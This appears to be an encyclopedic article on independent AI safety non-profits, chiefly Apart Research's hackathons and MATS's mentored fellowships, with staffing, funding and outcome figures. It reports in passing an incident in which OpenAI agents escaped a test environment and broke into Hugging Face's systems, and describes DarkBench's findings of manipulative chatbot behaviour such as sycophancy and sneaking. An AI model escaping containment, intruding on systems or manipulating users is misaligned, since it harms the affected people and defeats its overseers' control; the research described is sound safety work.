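# Independent AI safety organisations: non-profits that support research outside universities and AI companies

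## What independent AI safety organisations are and what they do

Independent AI safety organisations are groups, mostly non-profit, that work on the safety of artificial intelligence and are not part of a university, a government or a frontier lab. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI safety is the attempt to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend. Some independent groups run their own experiments on AI models. Others mainly support other people's research by teaching newcomers, finding them mentors, paying their living costs or helping their results reach readers.

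NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) describes AI safety as a coalition of camps whose priorities sometimes clash. Some researchers study whether models behave as intended. Others worry about systems that deceive their overseers or resist shutdown, and some critics think these worries distract from present harms, such as bias and the exploitation of workers who help train models. Most of the organisations that train and fund newcomers to AI safety grew out of the concern about catastrophe.

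### Four kinds of institution

AI safety research takes place in frontier labs, universities, government institutes and independent organisations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew part of its sample of safety papers from a list of 35 labs and some individual researchers. The list includes all four types of organisation, with Anthropic and Meta, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the UK AI Security Institute, and independents such as Redwood Research and Apart Research.

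Staff at frontier labs can study a system before its release, look inside it, and use more computing power than almost anyone else can afford. They also earn more. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) put the median salary of US professors of philosophy, political science and economics at $80,000 to $124,000, and the pay of an entry-level research economist at Anthropic at nearly three times that. But lab researchers lack independence, because their employer sells the systems they study.

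Universities can award degrees, and a tenured professor can spend ten years on a question that no customer or donor has asked.

Governments have powers that charities lack. In June 2026, according to Hashim, the White House told OpenAI not to release its model GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer. But government institutes depend on politics for their money and leaders. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026) described a draft bill that would give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body for evaluating AI models, a formal legal basis and $100 million a year. The next month the centre's head resigned, three months into the job, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* (2026).

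An independent organisation has no frontier models or legal powers, but its staff can choose their own question and start work soon after having the idea, if someone funds them. At Sampura Research, a recent example, Rishub Jain and Joshua Jacob, both formerly of Google, want to build a "judge", part human and part AI, to help companies stop their models from exploiting loopholes. NDTV Profit reported that by August 2026 they had raised $6.5 million and had pledges of another $4.2 million.

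An organisation is independent in this sense if it employs its own staff and decides what they work on, but it may still rely on other institutions. It may get most of its funding from Coefficient Giving (the field's largest funder, called Open Philanthropy until 2025), need an AI company's permission to test an unreleased model, and lose its best trainees to that same company.

A non-profit can also move work into a company. Ought was a non-profit that researched alignment, or how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In September 2023 it spun off its research assistant, Elicit, as a company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff to it. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), written by a contractor who had spent several weeks mapping the field, compares this with OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins and raises the question of how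 Ought's donors feel. Austin Chen replied that they are probably pleased. He roughly estimated that Ought spent about $10 million as a non-profit and got about $8 million back from selling its Elicit shares, money its board can now spend on the original mission.

### Doing research and helping others to do it

Research facilitation means helping other people do research, by supplying mentors, projects, money, computing power, office space, management or an audience. It overlaps with field-building, which is work meant to increase the number and skill of the people in a field. The common forms differ mainly in how much time they ask of a participant and how much they cost to run:

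- A hackathon gives teams a weekend and a theme, and ends in a short written report. Apart Research organises them.
- A course takes a group through a reading list with regular discussions. BlueDot Impact is the best-known provider.
- A fellowship gives a newcomer a mentor and a research project for weeks or months, often with a stipend. MATS (originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the standard example.
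- A shared office puts small groups and lone researchers in one building. The London Initiative for Safe AI runs one.
- A newsletter or forum carries research to people who would not otherwise see it. The Center for AI Safety publishes a newsletter for general readers.
- A grantmaker pays for work that others propose. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest.
- An incubator helps people start new organisations, with advice, contacts and sometimes first money. Catalyze Impact is one.

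Most of these programmes are open to outsiders. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), which lists funded or free routes into the field, notes that most of them state that applicants don't need a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning. Application windows are short, and many programmes run only once or twice a year.

Many organisations both do research and facilitate it, so the distinction between the two describes activities better than organisations. FAR.AI has its own research staff and runs a series of workshops on alignment. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to enter the field, lists FAR.AI among seven research institutes, including university centres, and adds that many of them run long fellowships or visitor programmes. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies AI policy and trains people to work on it. In its annual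 report for 2025, GovAI said that alumni had gone on that year to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

The usual argument for running an AI safety programme instead of doing the research is that a good founder or field-builder multiplies the work of many researchers. Ryan Kidd of MATS makes this argument in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), and adds that the field pushes potential founders away by giving researchers and prolific writers more status. He calls his post a set of "hot takes" and points out his conflict of interest as a founder. Marius Hobbhahn made a related case in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), shortly after starting Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. He claimed that the field had a lot of unused talent and that existing organisations were growing too slowly to absorb it. He too admitted to bias. Much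 of the case for more organisations comes from people who run them, which is a reason for some caution, though they also see the applications.

Some people doubt that training newcomers is the best way to add capacity. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) treats the several hundred people MATS has supported since 2021 as a meaningful number but small relative to the need, and examines whether IT consultancies, which already employ many engineers, could supply researchers faster. According to a remark quoted from the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the labs. The person who made the remark thought this was fine but wanted more effort spent on experienced people who could found and lead organisations.

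That remark is about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Suppose a fellow finishes her project and takes a job at Anthropic. The organiser will record a success whether or not the fellowship made a difference. It changed little about her career if Anthropic would have hired her anyway, but a great deal if she would otherwise have spent the next decade writing banking software.

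The recipient of a general support grant may spend it on anything within its mission. If rent goes up, a fellowship organiser with such a grant can move money from stipends to rent, which a grant for stipends alone would not allow. In fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity receives and administers money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. If researchers find a donor before they have a legal entity or a bank account, a sponsor can take the donation, pay their salaries and keep the accounts, typically for a fee. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative does something close to this on a larger scale. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, it manages research expenses for 26 groups and helps Coefficient Giving administer grants.

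### From two institutes to several dozen groups

The oldest organisation in the field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000. The Future of Humanity Institute followed at the University of Oxford in 2005. Both were small, and much of their work was philosophy or mathematical theory, because they could not experiment on the kind of AI systems they worried about, which did not yet exist. The field grew slowly for the next fifteen years. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in 2016, and GovAI says it was founded at about the same time.

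New organisations began to appear faster around 2021. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) includes a table of technical AI safety organisations, and 53 of its 69 entries were founded in 2021 or later. It lists MATS, Redwood Research and the office and research centre Constellation under 2021, Apart Research and the Center for AI Safety under 2022, and the evaluator METR under 2023. The table probably exaggerates the change somewhat, because it records only three closures, and a list compiled in 2025 will tend to miss groups that started in, say, 2012 and quietly stopped. Two of the three recorded closures are the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI's technical research, both of which ended in 2024. McAleese's other table lists MIRI as an advocacy group.

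The subjects of safety research also changed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted safety papers by subject and found that agent foundations (the theoretical study of how an ideal reasoning agent would behave) fell from 17.6% of papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and related work fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while papers on attacking, defending or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The shares are unstable for years with fewer than 50 papers, but the direction of change is fairly clear.

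This shift probably made large training programmes easier to run. A newcomer with a laptop and a modest budget can test a chatbot's safeguards and get a result within weeks, whereas few people could make progress on the theory of ideal agents in that time. By late 2026, there were enough projects on offer for an applicant to study them as data. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg collected the public project lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp to see which topics mentors considered promising.

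### How many people work in the field

The most widely used figures come from McAleese, who estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on AI safety in 2025. One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was about 400, including about 300 in technical research.

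His method was simple. He listed every organisation he could find, looked at each one's staff page, its LinkedIn presence and its published work, and then made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of FTEs. That gave 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organisations and 500 at 49 non-technical ones. McAleese does not divide his technical list by type of institution, but a rough sorting of the active entries looks like this:

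| Kind of institution | Technical FTEs, 2025 | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Independent organisations | about 250 | METR 31, Apart Research 30, MATS 20 |
| Universities | about 135 | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20 |
| Frontier labs | about 90 | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30 |
| Start-up companies | about 75 | Goodfire 29 |
| Government bodies | about 50 | UK AI Security Institute 50 |

On these numbers, independent organisations employ the most technical safety staff, but that conclusion may not hold because the entries for the labs are almost certainly too low. McAleese counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and he accepts that many other lab employees may do such work part of the time. For a March 2026 column, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Parmy Olson asked the London firm Glass.ai to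 count safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai found 373, including 119 at Anthropic, among more than 11,000 employees. Its count included temporary fellows and people who hunt for bugs in return for rewards, so it isn't directly comparable with McAleese's. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figure too low, though none gave another. If the true number is close to 373, the labs employ more safety staff than all the independent groups in McAleese's technical table.

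The total is probably too low as well. A reader of McAleese's post noticed that his estimates for past years keep rising. In 2022 he put the technical field of 2016 at under 50 people, and in 2025 he put it at over 100. The reader inferred that he is probably missing many people now too, and that the true figure might be 50 to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 FTEs for technical work. McAleese replied that the revision came partly from a longer list and partly from a change of model. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person to its current size, whereas in 2025 he assumed that it had been its current size from the start. His 2025 figures therefore count 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010.

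This also affects the growth rate. An increase from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year, but some of that comes from the longer list. The curve McAleese fitted to his technical data gives 21% a year, which is likely too low because inflated early figures make later growth look smaller. The true rate could be below or above the range between these two figures.

No comparable total for 2026 seems to be public yet. In spring 2026, MATS paid for a map of the whole field, with headcount and spending for every organisation, and the contractor expected a formal report later in the year. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* explains some of the difficulty of counting staff. Some people are listed as leaders of several organisations, often because they helped to fund them, and contractors are not listed at all. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, spends perhaps 10 to 25% of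 its effort on AI and the rest on other global problems, so it is unclear what share of its staff to count. The map also describes the field just before a large inflow of new money in 2026, so its numbers will be out of date when they appear.

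## Apart Research: weekend hackathons that lead to a fellowship

Apart Research calls its weekend hackathons sprints. The first was in November 2022, and most participants attend online. Apart helps the best teams turn their results into papers.

McAleese counted 30 full-time-equivalent staff at Apart, but Apart said in November 2025 that it had about 4 full-time staff, and its budget a few months earlier had covered 8. McAleese's count probably includes the fellows, mostly part-time and unpaid, who do much of Apart's research.

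### From a weekend to a paper

A software engineer who has a full-time job and has read a little about AI safety, for example, can sign up for a sprint for free to find out whether she would be any good at the research. She finds a team, and over about 48 hours they pick a problem within the sprint's theme, try an approach and write a short report, with any code they produced.

Apart usually runs its hackathons with help from other organisations. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), scheduled for December, is about distinguishing AI agents that act on their own from those that a person is steering. Its co-organiser is Abarian, a security research lab that works on early warning of incidents involving AI agents. Cash prizes total $8,000, and Adaption, one of four sponsors, gives every participant $500 in credits for its model-training platform. The top teams can expect an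 interview, or a conversation about a fellowship, with Abarian and Apart. The *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), scheduled for November, has $4,000 in prizes and another $4,000 for people who attend in person at the Los Angeles office of AE Studio, a partner.

Sponsors can also help choose the winners. At a biosecurity sprint that Apart ran with BlueDot Impact and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub in April 2026, each of the four tracks had a sponsor that contributed mentors and judges. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned panel of more than 40 judges, who would score reports on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. A panel of that size leaves any single sponsor little influence over the results.

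If the judges like our engineer's report, Apart invites her team to Studio. Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community* reports that 5 to 20% of projects get this far, and there is no separate application. According to Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, the team first spends about two weeks turning the weekend report into a polished write-up. If they have time, they then spend about four weeks on a formal research proposal, which may also serve as a grant application. Apart provides guides and templates, and staff give feedback in voice calls when a team asks for it.

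Apart then chooses the proposals that suit its Fellowship. It also looks for people who are reliable, can work in a remote team and have enough time. It sometimes places a reliable person on another team when their own proposal fails. About 40% of Studio participants go on to the Fellowship. Multiplying the two rates suggests that between 2% and 8% of sprint projects reach the Fellowship.

The Fellowship lasts four to six months, or 12 to 24 weeks in another of Apart's descriptions, and takes at least 10 hours a week. Our engineer can keep her job, and will probably need to, because Apart pays no stipend by default. Apart pays for computing power and conference travel, and helps fellows apply for grants. She and her teammates are the lead authors of whatever they publish. A research manager keeps the project on track, and more senior researchers give occasional advice. This lets Apart take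 more teams than it has expert mentors for, but it leaves newcomers to the field in charge of the scientific direction. Peer reviewers at a conference or workshop make the final assessment of the work.

Most people leave after the first weekend, as Apart intends. It would rather spend staff time on a few strong projects than take everyone through every stage.

Studio may no longer be a separate stage. Apart introduced it in late 2024 to make selection more efficient, but in its announcements for the November and December 2026 sprints, it offers winners only a fast track to the Fellowship.

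### Sprints to order

An organisation with a research question can pay Apart Research to put it to a few hundred people. Around the end of 2023, Apart reported sponsorships and contracts of $1,000 to $20,000 each.

METR measures what AI agents can do and needs many tasks to test them on. Each task needs instructions, files for the agent to work with and a way to score the result, so writing one is slow. But a good engineer can do it without knowing much about AI safety. Apart says it produced hundreds of tasks for METR while METR looked for people to hire. The two organisations held a joint hackathon in March 2024. One participant, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, later joined METR's technical staff, which Apart attributes largely to the event.

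The Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies how AI systems interact, wanted material for a report on the risks from many AI agents acting at once. Its sprint drew over 150 sign-ups and 21 submissions. Two of these became workshop papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and two contributed to the report. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, said more people took part than he had expected.

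Partners can also commission a whole fellowship. In 2026 Apart Research and Atlas Computing ran one on secure program synthesis, which aims to get AI systems to write code that provably does what its users want. Outside experts proposed the projects, and Apart Research asked fellows for at least eight hours a week. Fellows and mentors were unpaid by default but could ask for a stipend. Apart Research told potential mentors that organisations had used such programmes as work trials, because working with someone for four months gives a clear idea of whether to hire them. This is useful to employers, but fellows without a stipend go through a long unpaid trial, which suits people who have another income.

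### The AI Incident Response Sprint, September 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later Apart and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, held a three-day sprint on the incident. The sprint aimed to turn the public evidence into methods that defenders and regulators could use, according to allai.events' *AI Incident Response Sprint* (2026).

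Schipper (2026), one of the judges, describes the work in *Eight reports, one bar*. There were 971 sign-ups and 234 entries, and he read eight of the entries. Apart had estimated 20 to 30 minutes per report, including written feedback. At that rate, reviewing every entry once would take 78 to 117 hours.

Judges scored each report from 1 to 5 on how much impact it would have if it worked, how well the team carried it out, and how clearly they presented it. Under Apart's public scoring guide, a 3 means "solid hackathon work", and no more than about 5 to 10% of projects should get a 5 on any of the three criteria.

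Schipper expected his standards to slip as he read, so he took precautions. He asked the same questions of every report, and let each answer affect only one score. He also worked out some ceilings from the guide. Level 3 for execution requires a team to acknowledge its limitations, for example, so a report that never did so could not get a 3. For each project he wrote one sentence explaining the score. Before submitting, he ran a script that compared the first four reports with the last four:

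| Average score | First four reports | Last four reports | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| Execution | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.38 |
| Presentation | 2.50 | 3.25 | 2.88 |

Schipper concluded that he had become more lenient, especially about presentation. This isn't certain, because the gap in presentation scores is a total of three points across four reports, and the later teams may simply have written better. But when he reread the first four reports, he decided that he had been too harsh on two of them, so at least some of the difference came from his grading.

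The scores affect who gets invited to the next stage, so a team could miss out because a judge read its report at the start of the evening. The risk is smaller if several judges read each report and Apart averages their scores.

Schipper gave none of the eight reports a 5, which is about what the guide predicts for that number, and thought two "stood up properly". He considered this normal for an event that requires no previous experience.

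### What participants say about it

In June 2026 Apart ran a sprint for the Global South, with 17 in-person hubs in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific, and 216 submissions. The organiser in Bogotá published unusually full figures. The hub accepted about 60 of 179 applicants, 33 turned up on the Friday, and 25 of those submitted a report. Sixteen people at the hub answered Apart's survey after the event. All were satisfied, and on average they rated their likelihood of recommending the event at 9.3 out of 10. Ten said the weekend had been at least five times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. Fourteen said they were now trying to move into AI safety work.

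These answers are encouraging, but they are weak evidence. Only about half of the people who came on Friday replied, and those who had dropped out or disliked the event were probably less likely to. The hub had also picked applicants partly for their interest in the subject. And people who are trying to change career just after an exciting weekend may not have done so a year later. The organiser recommended treating the result with caution.

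*Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*, by AI Safety México, describes Mérida and Guadalajara, two other hubs of the same event. Of the 106 people who registered, 65 attended. They formed about 19 teams and submitted 19 projects, one of which Apart selected for its Fellowship. No participant had published or done research in AI safety before. On the first day the organisers held a three-hour practice hackathon and found that many people had what they called an "industry MVP mindset" (an MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version a company can release). These participants expected to build something and demonstrate it, so mentors had to steer them towards asking a question and testing an answer.

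### Hackathons as a way of doing research

The main argument for the method is that many people work on the same problem independently. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues argue that a sprint draws on a wider pool than a specialist conference, and that comparing the results can show which problems are tractable and what the field has overlooked. Sprints are also quick to organise. A university that wanted to study the Hugging Face incident would need to find a supervisor, a student and a grant, which could take more than two months.

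The hackathons also let people prove themselves without credentials or a career break. Apart Research has objected to the idea that it is a training scheme for undergraduates. It said in 2025 that most sprint participants were graduate students or people further along, and that about 30 to 40% were mid-career technical people. The mix varies a lot between events, and the Mexican participants were mostly students or early in their careers.

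Apart has named several ways the method could fail. Sprints could run out of new ideas. Newcomers could spend their time on unimportant questions because they don't yet know which ones matter, and Apart's staff could make the same mistake when choosing themes. Some results could help people do harm. For the biosecurity sprint, the organisers arranged to review reports before publication, hold back any code that would make misuse easier, and rule out tracks that involved directly attacking existing safety measures.

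The most important objection is that Apart's successful participants might have done just as well without it. A reviewer raised this on Manifund, a website where projects ask for money and donors discuss them in public, and wondered if it would be more efficient to fund individuals directly. Apart Research replied that a peer-reviewed paper is nearly necessary for most research careers, and that its participants were unlikely to produce one as quickly without help. As evidence for the first point, it said that fellows had spent most of their job interviews talking about their Apart project. It admitted that evidence for the second was harder to find, and relied on what the fellows themselves believed. It responded to the suggestion of funding individuals by saying that sprints find people other funders wouldn't notice.

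The last answer is the most convincing, since a grantmaker can't fund someone it has never heard of. The others are weaker. Luke Marks, a former fellow who went on to a research fellowship at Anthropic, estimated that Apart had saved him one and a half to two years. He may be right, but people good enough to succeed at Apart are also good enough to succeed elsewhere, and they can't know how their careers would have gone without it.

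Apart could get better evidence without spending much. If judges' scores are as noisy as Schipper's experience suggests, teams just above and just below the cut-off for the next stage are about equally good. Following both groups for two years would show much more about the effect of the later stages than testimonials do. It wouldn't show the effect of the sprint itself, because both groups took part in one.

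### Why the totals do not give a success rate

Apart has published totals at several points. The latest are from Apart Research's *About* page in late 2026:

| | End of 2023 | Mid-2025 | November 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 19 | 42 | 45 | 50+ |
| Participants | 1,248 | 3,500+ | 5,000+ | 8,700+ |
| Projects or reports | 209 | no figure | 485 | 1,700+ |
| Fellows | 24 | 105 | 105 | 100+ |
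| Publications | 3 accepted | 22 peer-reviewed | 22 peer-reviewed | 60+ |
| Placements | 2 expected | 26 | 30 | no figure |

The share of Apart's fellows who got a job in the field is not necessarily 29% (30 placements divided by 105 fellows). The placements include people whom Apart credits to a hackathon, some of whom may never have been fellows. Also, a fellow who started in October 2025 had little time to find a job by November.

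Some of the numbers are also out of date. Apart labelled its November 2025 totals as updated that month, but it still listed 22 publications, the same as in mid-2025, and the same post mentions a new paper at the main NeurIPS conference and several at its workshops. Apart has also quoted the 485 reports beside a total of 3,000 participants. That would be about one report for every six participants, compared with one for every ten if the 485 belong with the 5,000.

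This makes the rise to 1,700 projects hard to interpret. It implies more than 1,200 new projects in about a year. Three large sprints in 2026, on manipulation, the Global South and incident response, account for 520 of them, and the organisers of the biosecurity sprint expected at least 100 teams. Other sprints could explain the rest, including one in November 2025 with over 1,000 participants, but part of the increase probably comes from Apart counting reports it had previously left out.

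"Publications" may have changed meaning as well. In 2025 Apart counted peer-reviewed papers written or co-written by its fellows. The later figure of more than 60 is for "publications in AI safety", which could include work that wasn't peer-reviewed or papers by Apart's own staff. "Participants" is also vague, because it could mean everyone who registered or only those who came. In Mexico, 63% more people registered than came.

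Apart has grown, and its recent sprints are several times larger than its early ones. The totals don't show how likely a participant is to end up doing AI safety research.

### What a place costs, and who else pays

In November 2025 Apart told donors that about $1,000 would support one person in Studio, $5,000 one person in the Fellowship, and $12,500 a hackathon for 300 or more people. That summer it had given somewhat different figures of $50,000 for three sprints, or nearly $17,000 each, and $100,000 for four peer-reviewed papers.

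These averages look roughly right given Apart's total spending. Between the end of 2023 and mid-2025, Apart ran about 15 sprints and took on about 54 fellows a year. At $17,000 a sprint and $5,000 a fellow, plus 40 Studio places, the total is about $570,000 a year, compared with the roughly $680,000 Apart raised in the 12 months before its mid-2025 appeal.

But the prices leave out most of what other people contribute. Companies donate computing power, which Apart estimates is worth over $5,000 for each fellow, so a Fellowship place uses at least $10,000 of resources. Sponsors often pay for the prizes, which came to more than $20,000 at the November 2025 sprint. Fellows put in at least 120 to 240 hours without pay, and judges contribute their evenings.

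In-person hubs cost extra. The one in Bogotá cost about $3,430, of which Apart paid about $3,030, and its organiser worked nights and weekends for six weeks without pay. Participants there got no computing credits and paid for rented processors themselves. The two Mexican hubs had free venues and cost about $2,300 together. If the other hubs were as cheap as the Mexican ones, all 17 would have cost close to $20,000, more than Apart's price for a whole hackathon.

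Apart says it can take two or three times as many people at a hackathon for little more money, so each additional participant would cost much less than the average. This is plausible for an online event, though the extra reports still need judges.

### DarkBench

Apart's best-known research is DarkBench, a test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots that is equivalent to "dark patterns" in design. A dark pattern gets users to do something they didn't intend or that isn't in their interest, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel.

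The test has 660 prompts in six categories. Brand bias means favouring the products of the company that made the chatbot. User retention means encouraging the user to feel attached to the chatbot, for instance by posing as a friend. Sycophancy means agreeing with whatever the user believes. Anthropomorphism means claiming human feelings or experiences, harmful generation means producing dangerous content, and sneaking means changing the meaning of a text when asked only to summarise or reword it. The researchers gave the prompts to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, and used three other language models to judge whether each reply showed the behaviour being tested.

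On average, 48% of conversations contained a dark pattern. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. Overall rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%.

The prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour, so ordinary users would see it in less than half of their conversations. The categories also don't fit together perfectly. A company gains from building its chatbot to recommend its own products, but it is hard to see what it gains from a chatbot that writes dangerous instructions. The tested models are now more than two years old, but anyone can run the prompts on a newer model, so the method is probably the contribution that has lasted.

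DarkBench was selected for an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, another major machine learning conference, which Apart says put it in the top 1.8%. Apart also says the paper led the EU AI Office to invite Esben Kran, Apart's co-founder and chief executive at the time, to help with tests for manipulation. The office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models.

### The 2025 appeal

Within weeks of that success, Apart was close to running out of money. Its existing funding ended in June 2025, and on Manifund it asked for $954,800 to cover the next 12 months. Staff pay for 8 FTEs made up $691,200 of this, or $86,400 each. Another $156,000 was for programmes and travel, and $107,600 for overheads, including $47,600 for Ashgro, its fiscal sponsor. Apart set out what smaller amounts would buy:

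- $120,000 would keep the organisation in existence, but it would have to cut staff and all its programmes.
- $238,700 would keep research and events going for three months.
- $477,400 would last until the end of the year.

A past donor asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many of the field's funders and staff use, why an organisation with eight staff had no reserves. The Manifund page had raised $346 by then.

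Apart's leadership replied that it had plenty of grants for particular research projects, which it thought were fairly easy to get, but lacked money for the organisation as a whole and for field-building. For that it depended mostly on three funders: Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed. The Long-Term Future Fund turned Apart down because it was itself short of money and couldn't afford a grant of that size. Apart had been confident of getting the grant because it had done better than it promised with the previous one, and it says its application was the second-highest rated of those its grant officer handled. Open Philanthropy gave less than Apart had hoped. Funders also took a long time to decide, which is why the appeal came so late.

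In the reply, Apart admits to several mistakes. It planned its growth by extending its funding trend from 2022 to 2024, and assumed that money for AI safety would increase as AI became more capable. It took past success with a funder as a sign that the funder would support it again. It didn't spend enough time in San Francisco and London, where it could have met funders and answered their doubts before they decided. It also underestimated how much personal stories count in an application.

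Most of this is believable, and Apart deserves some credit for listing its errors in public, but this is only Apart's account. Apart thought Open Philanthropy had reviewed its work too superficially, and compared itself to companies such as Airbnb that early investors rejected. Open Philanthropy may have understood the programme well and judged that other uses of the money were better. With so little evidence about counterfactual impact, a careful grantmaker could reasonably have decided either way.

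Apart survived with a smaller staff. It ran five more hackathons between June and November 2025 with about 4 full-time staff, half the number it had budgeted for. It said it was working at capacity and couldn't support all the qualified applicants, and asked donors for $80,000 to $100,000 for each of three new posts. Kran had stepped down as chief executive, and Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, a research engineer at the time of the appeal, later took over. By late 2026 Apart listed eight staff again. Of the six team members named in the appeal, only Raldúa was still on the staff list, though the former research director remained as an adviser.

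### Research of its own on manipulation

The new team does different work. Apart now says its research focuses on harmful manipulation by advanced AI, and that its other activity is running sprints and fellowships. Of the eight staff, four are research scientists or evaluation engineers, and two run the sprints and the Fellowship. Two of the researchers, Jerome Wynne and Jaco Du Toit, have built tests for the UK AI Security Institute. A third, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, worked on evaluation at Cambridge and has advised the European Commission on enforcing the EU AI Act. Akash Kundu worked on DarkBench.

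The sprints have helped with the change of subject. In January 2026, Apart and the organisers of a workshop at a Paris conference held a sprint on manipulation. More than 500 people took part and submitted 70 projects, and the best teams presented posters at the workshop the following month.

The choice of subject builds on DarkBench and the interest it attracted in Brussels. Funding may also have influenced the choice. In its 2025 reply to the donor, Apart said that organisations with a single technical agenda find it easier to raise funds, but that choosing its research for that reason would go against its purpose of exploring neglected topics. A year later it had a single main topic, manipulation. That topic may well still be neglected, in which case Apart has lost little by specialising and has a better chance of paying its staff from the project grants it could always get.

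## MATS: full-time research under a mentor

MATS requires a much bigger commitment from newcomers than Apart does, and gives them much more support. A fellow moves to Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks and works full-time on a project under an established researcher. MATS pays a stipend and covers computing power, housing, meals and travel. Most fellows then stay on for another 6 to 12 months. By August 2026, MATS counted 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors, many of them employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

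### Getting in

Candidates apply to MATS as a whole first, and to particular mentors later. MATS divides its work into seven tracks, or broad research areas. The empirical track is for experiments on AI models. The others are theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. Each track has several streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda.

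For the programme that begins in January 2027, MATS asked applicants to describe their background, write two long answers, name two referees, and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who passed this stage on the empirical track then took a research judgement test, a coding test lasting three to five hours, or both, before choosing and ranking streams. Applicants to the other tracks chose streams without taking these extra tests.

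The mentors make the final choice. They read the applications to their own stream, often interview applicants or set them a piece of work, and rank the ones they would like to take. A matching process combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants'. Applicants can apply to as many streams as they like. MATS's *Autumn 2026* compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. It forbids applicants to use language models for any part of the application unless a test allows it.

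A few mentors add a longer trial. Neel Nanda, who studies how AI models work internally at Google DeepMind, planned to put about 32 candidates through five weeks of online work in early 2026 and keep about eight for the summer.

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, has said that its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% counting only applicants who completed every stage. Mentors compete for places too. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to admit about 80. MATS chooses among mentors by asking experts with differing views of the field how good they think each research direction is.

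### The weeks of research

Streams differ in how fellows choose projects and work with mentors. In the Anthropic stream, mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows try projects out for about a week, then submit their preferences. From the second week, each fellow has a project, and the mentor who pitched it is their primary mentor. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, hosts its fellows in its own offices, and most of them work on several projects. One biosecurity mentor lets the fellow pick almost any project within the field, offers two half-hour meetings a week, and warns applicants not to expect help with debugging code.

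MATS expects fellows to do 40 hours of research a week. It tells them they should get at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages between meetings. Fellows usually hand in a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. They share offices, housing and meals. MATS employs full-time community managers and holds weekly social events and short talks in which fellows describe their research to each other (MATS, 2026).

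### What a research manager does

Fellows can take problems such as a late reimbursement or a quarrel with a collaborator to their research manager. This saves time with their mentor, whom they may see for only an hour a week.

In *About my Job*, a former senior research manager in London describes meeting each fellow for about 30 minutes a week to ask about progress and well-being, discuss results, plan the next experiments, set goals, and work out what to ask the mentor. The manager spent roughly another hour per fellow reading drafts, checking job and grant applications, and sorting out logistics. Managers also write progress summaries for mentors, which leaves more of the mentor's hour for research.

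This manager had spent ten years as a technical product manager in financial services. The manager found that a deep understanding of the research was not always necessary, because questions about priorities and uncertainties help even when the person asking them could not run the experiment. Disagreeing with fellows was harder, but too much encouragement and too little criticism at the start can lead a fellow to run experiments that won't show anything.

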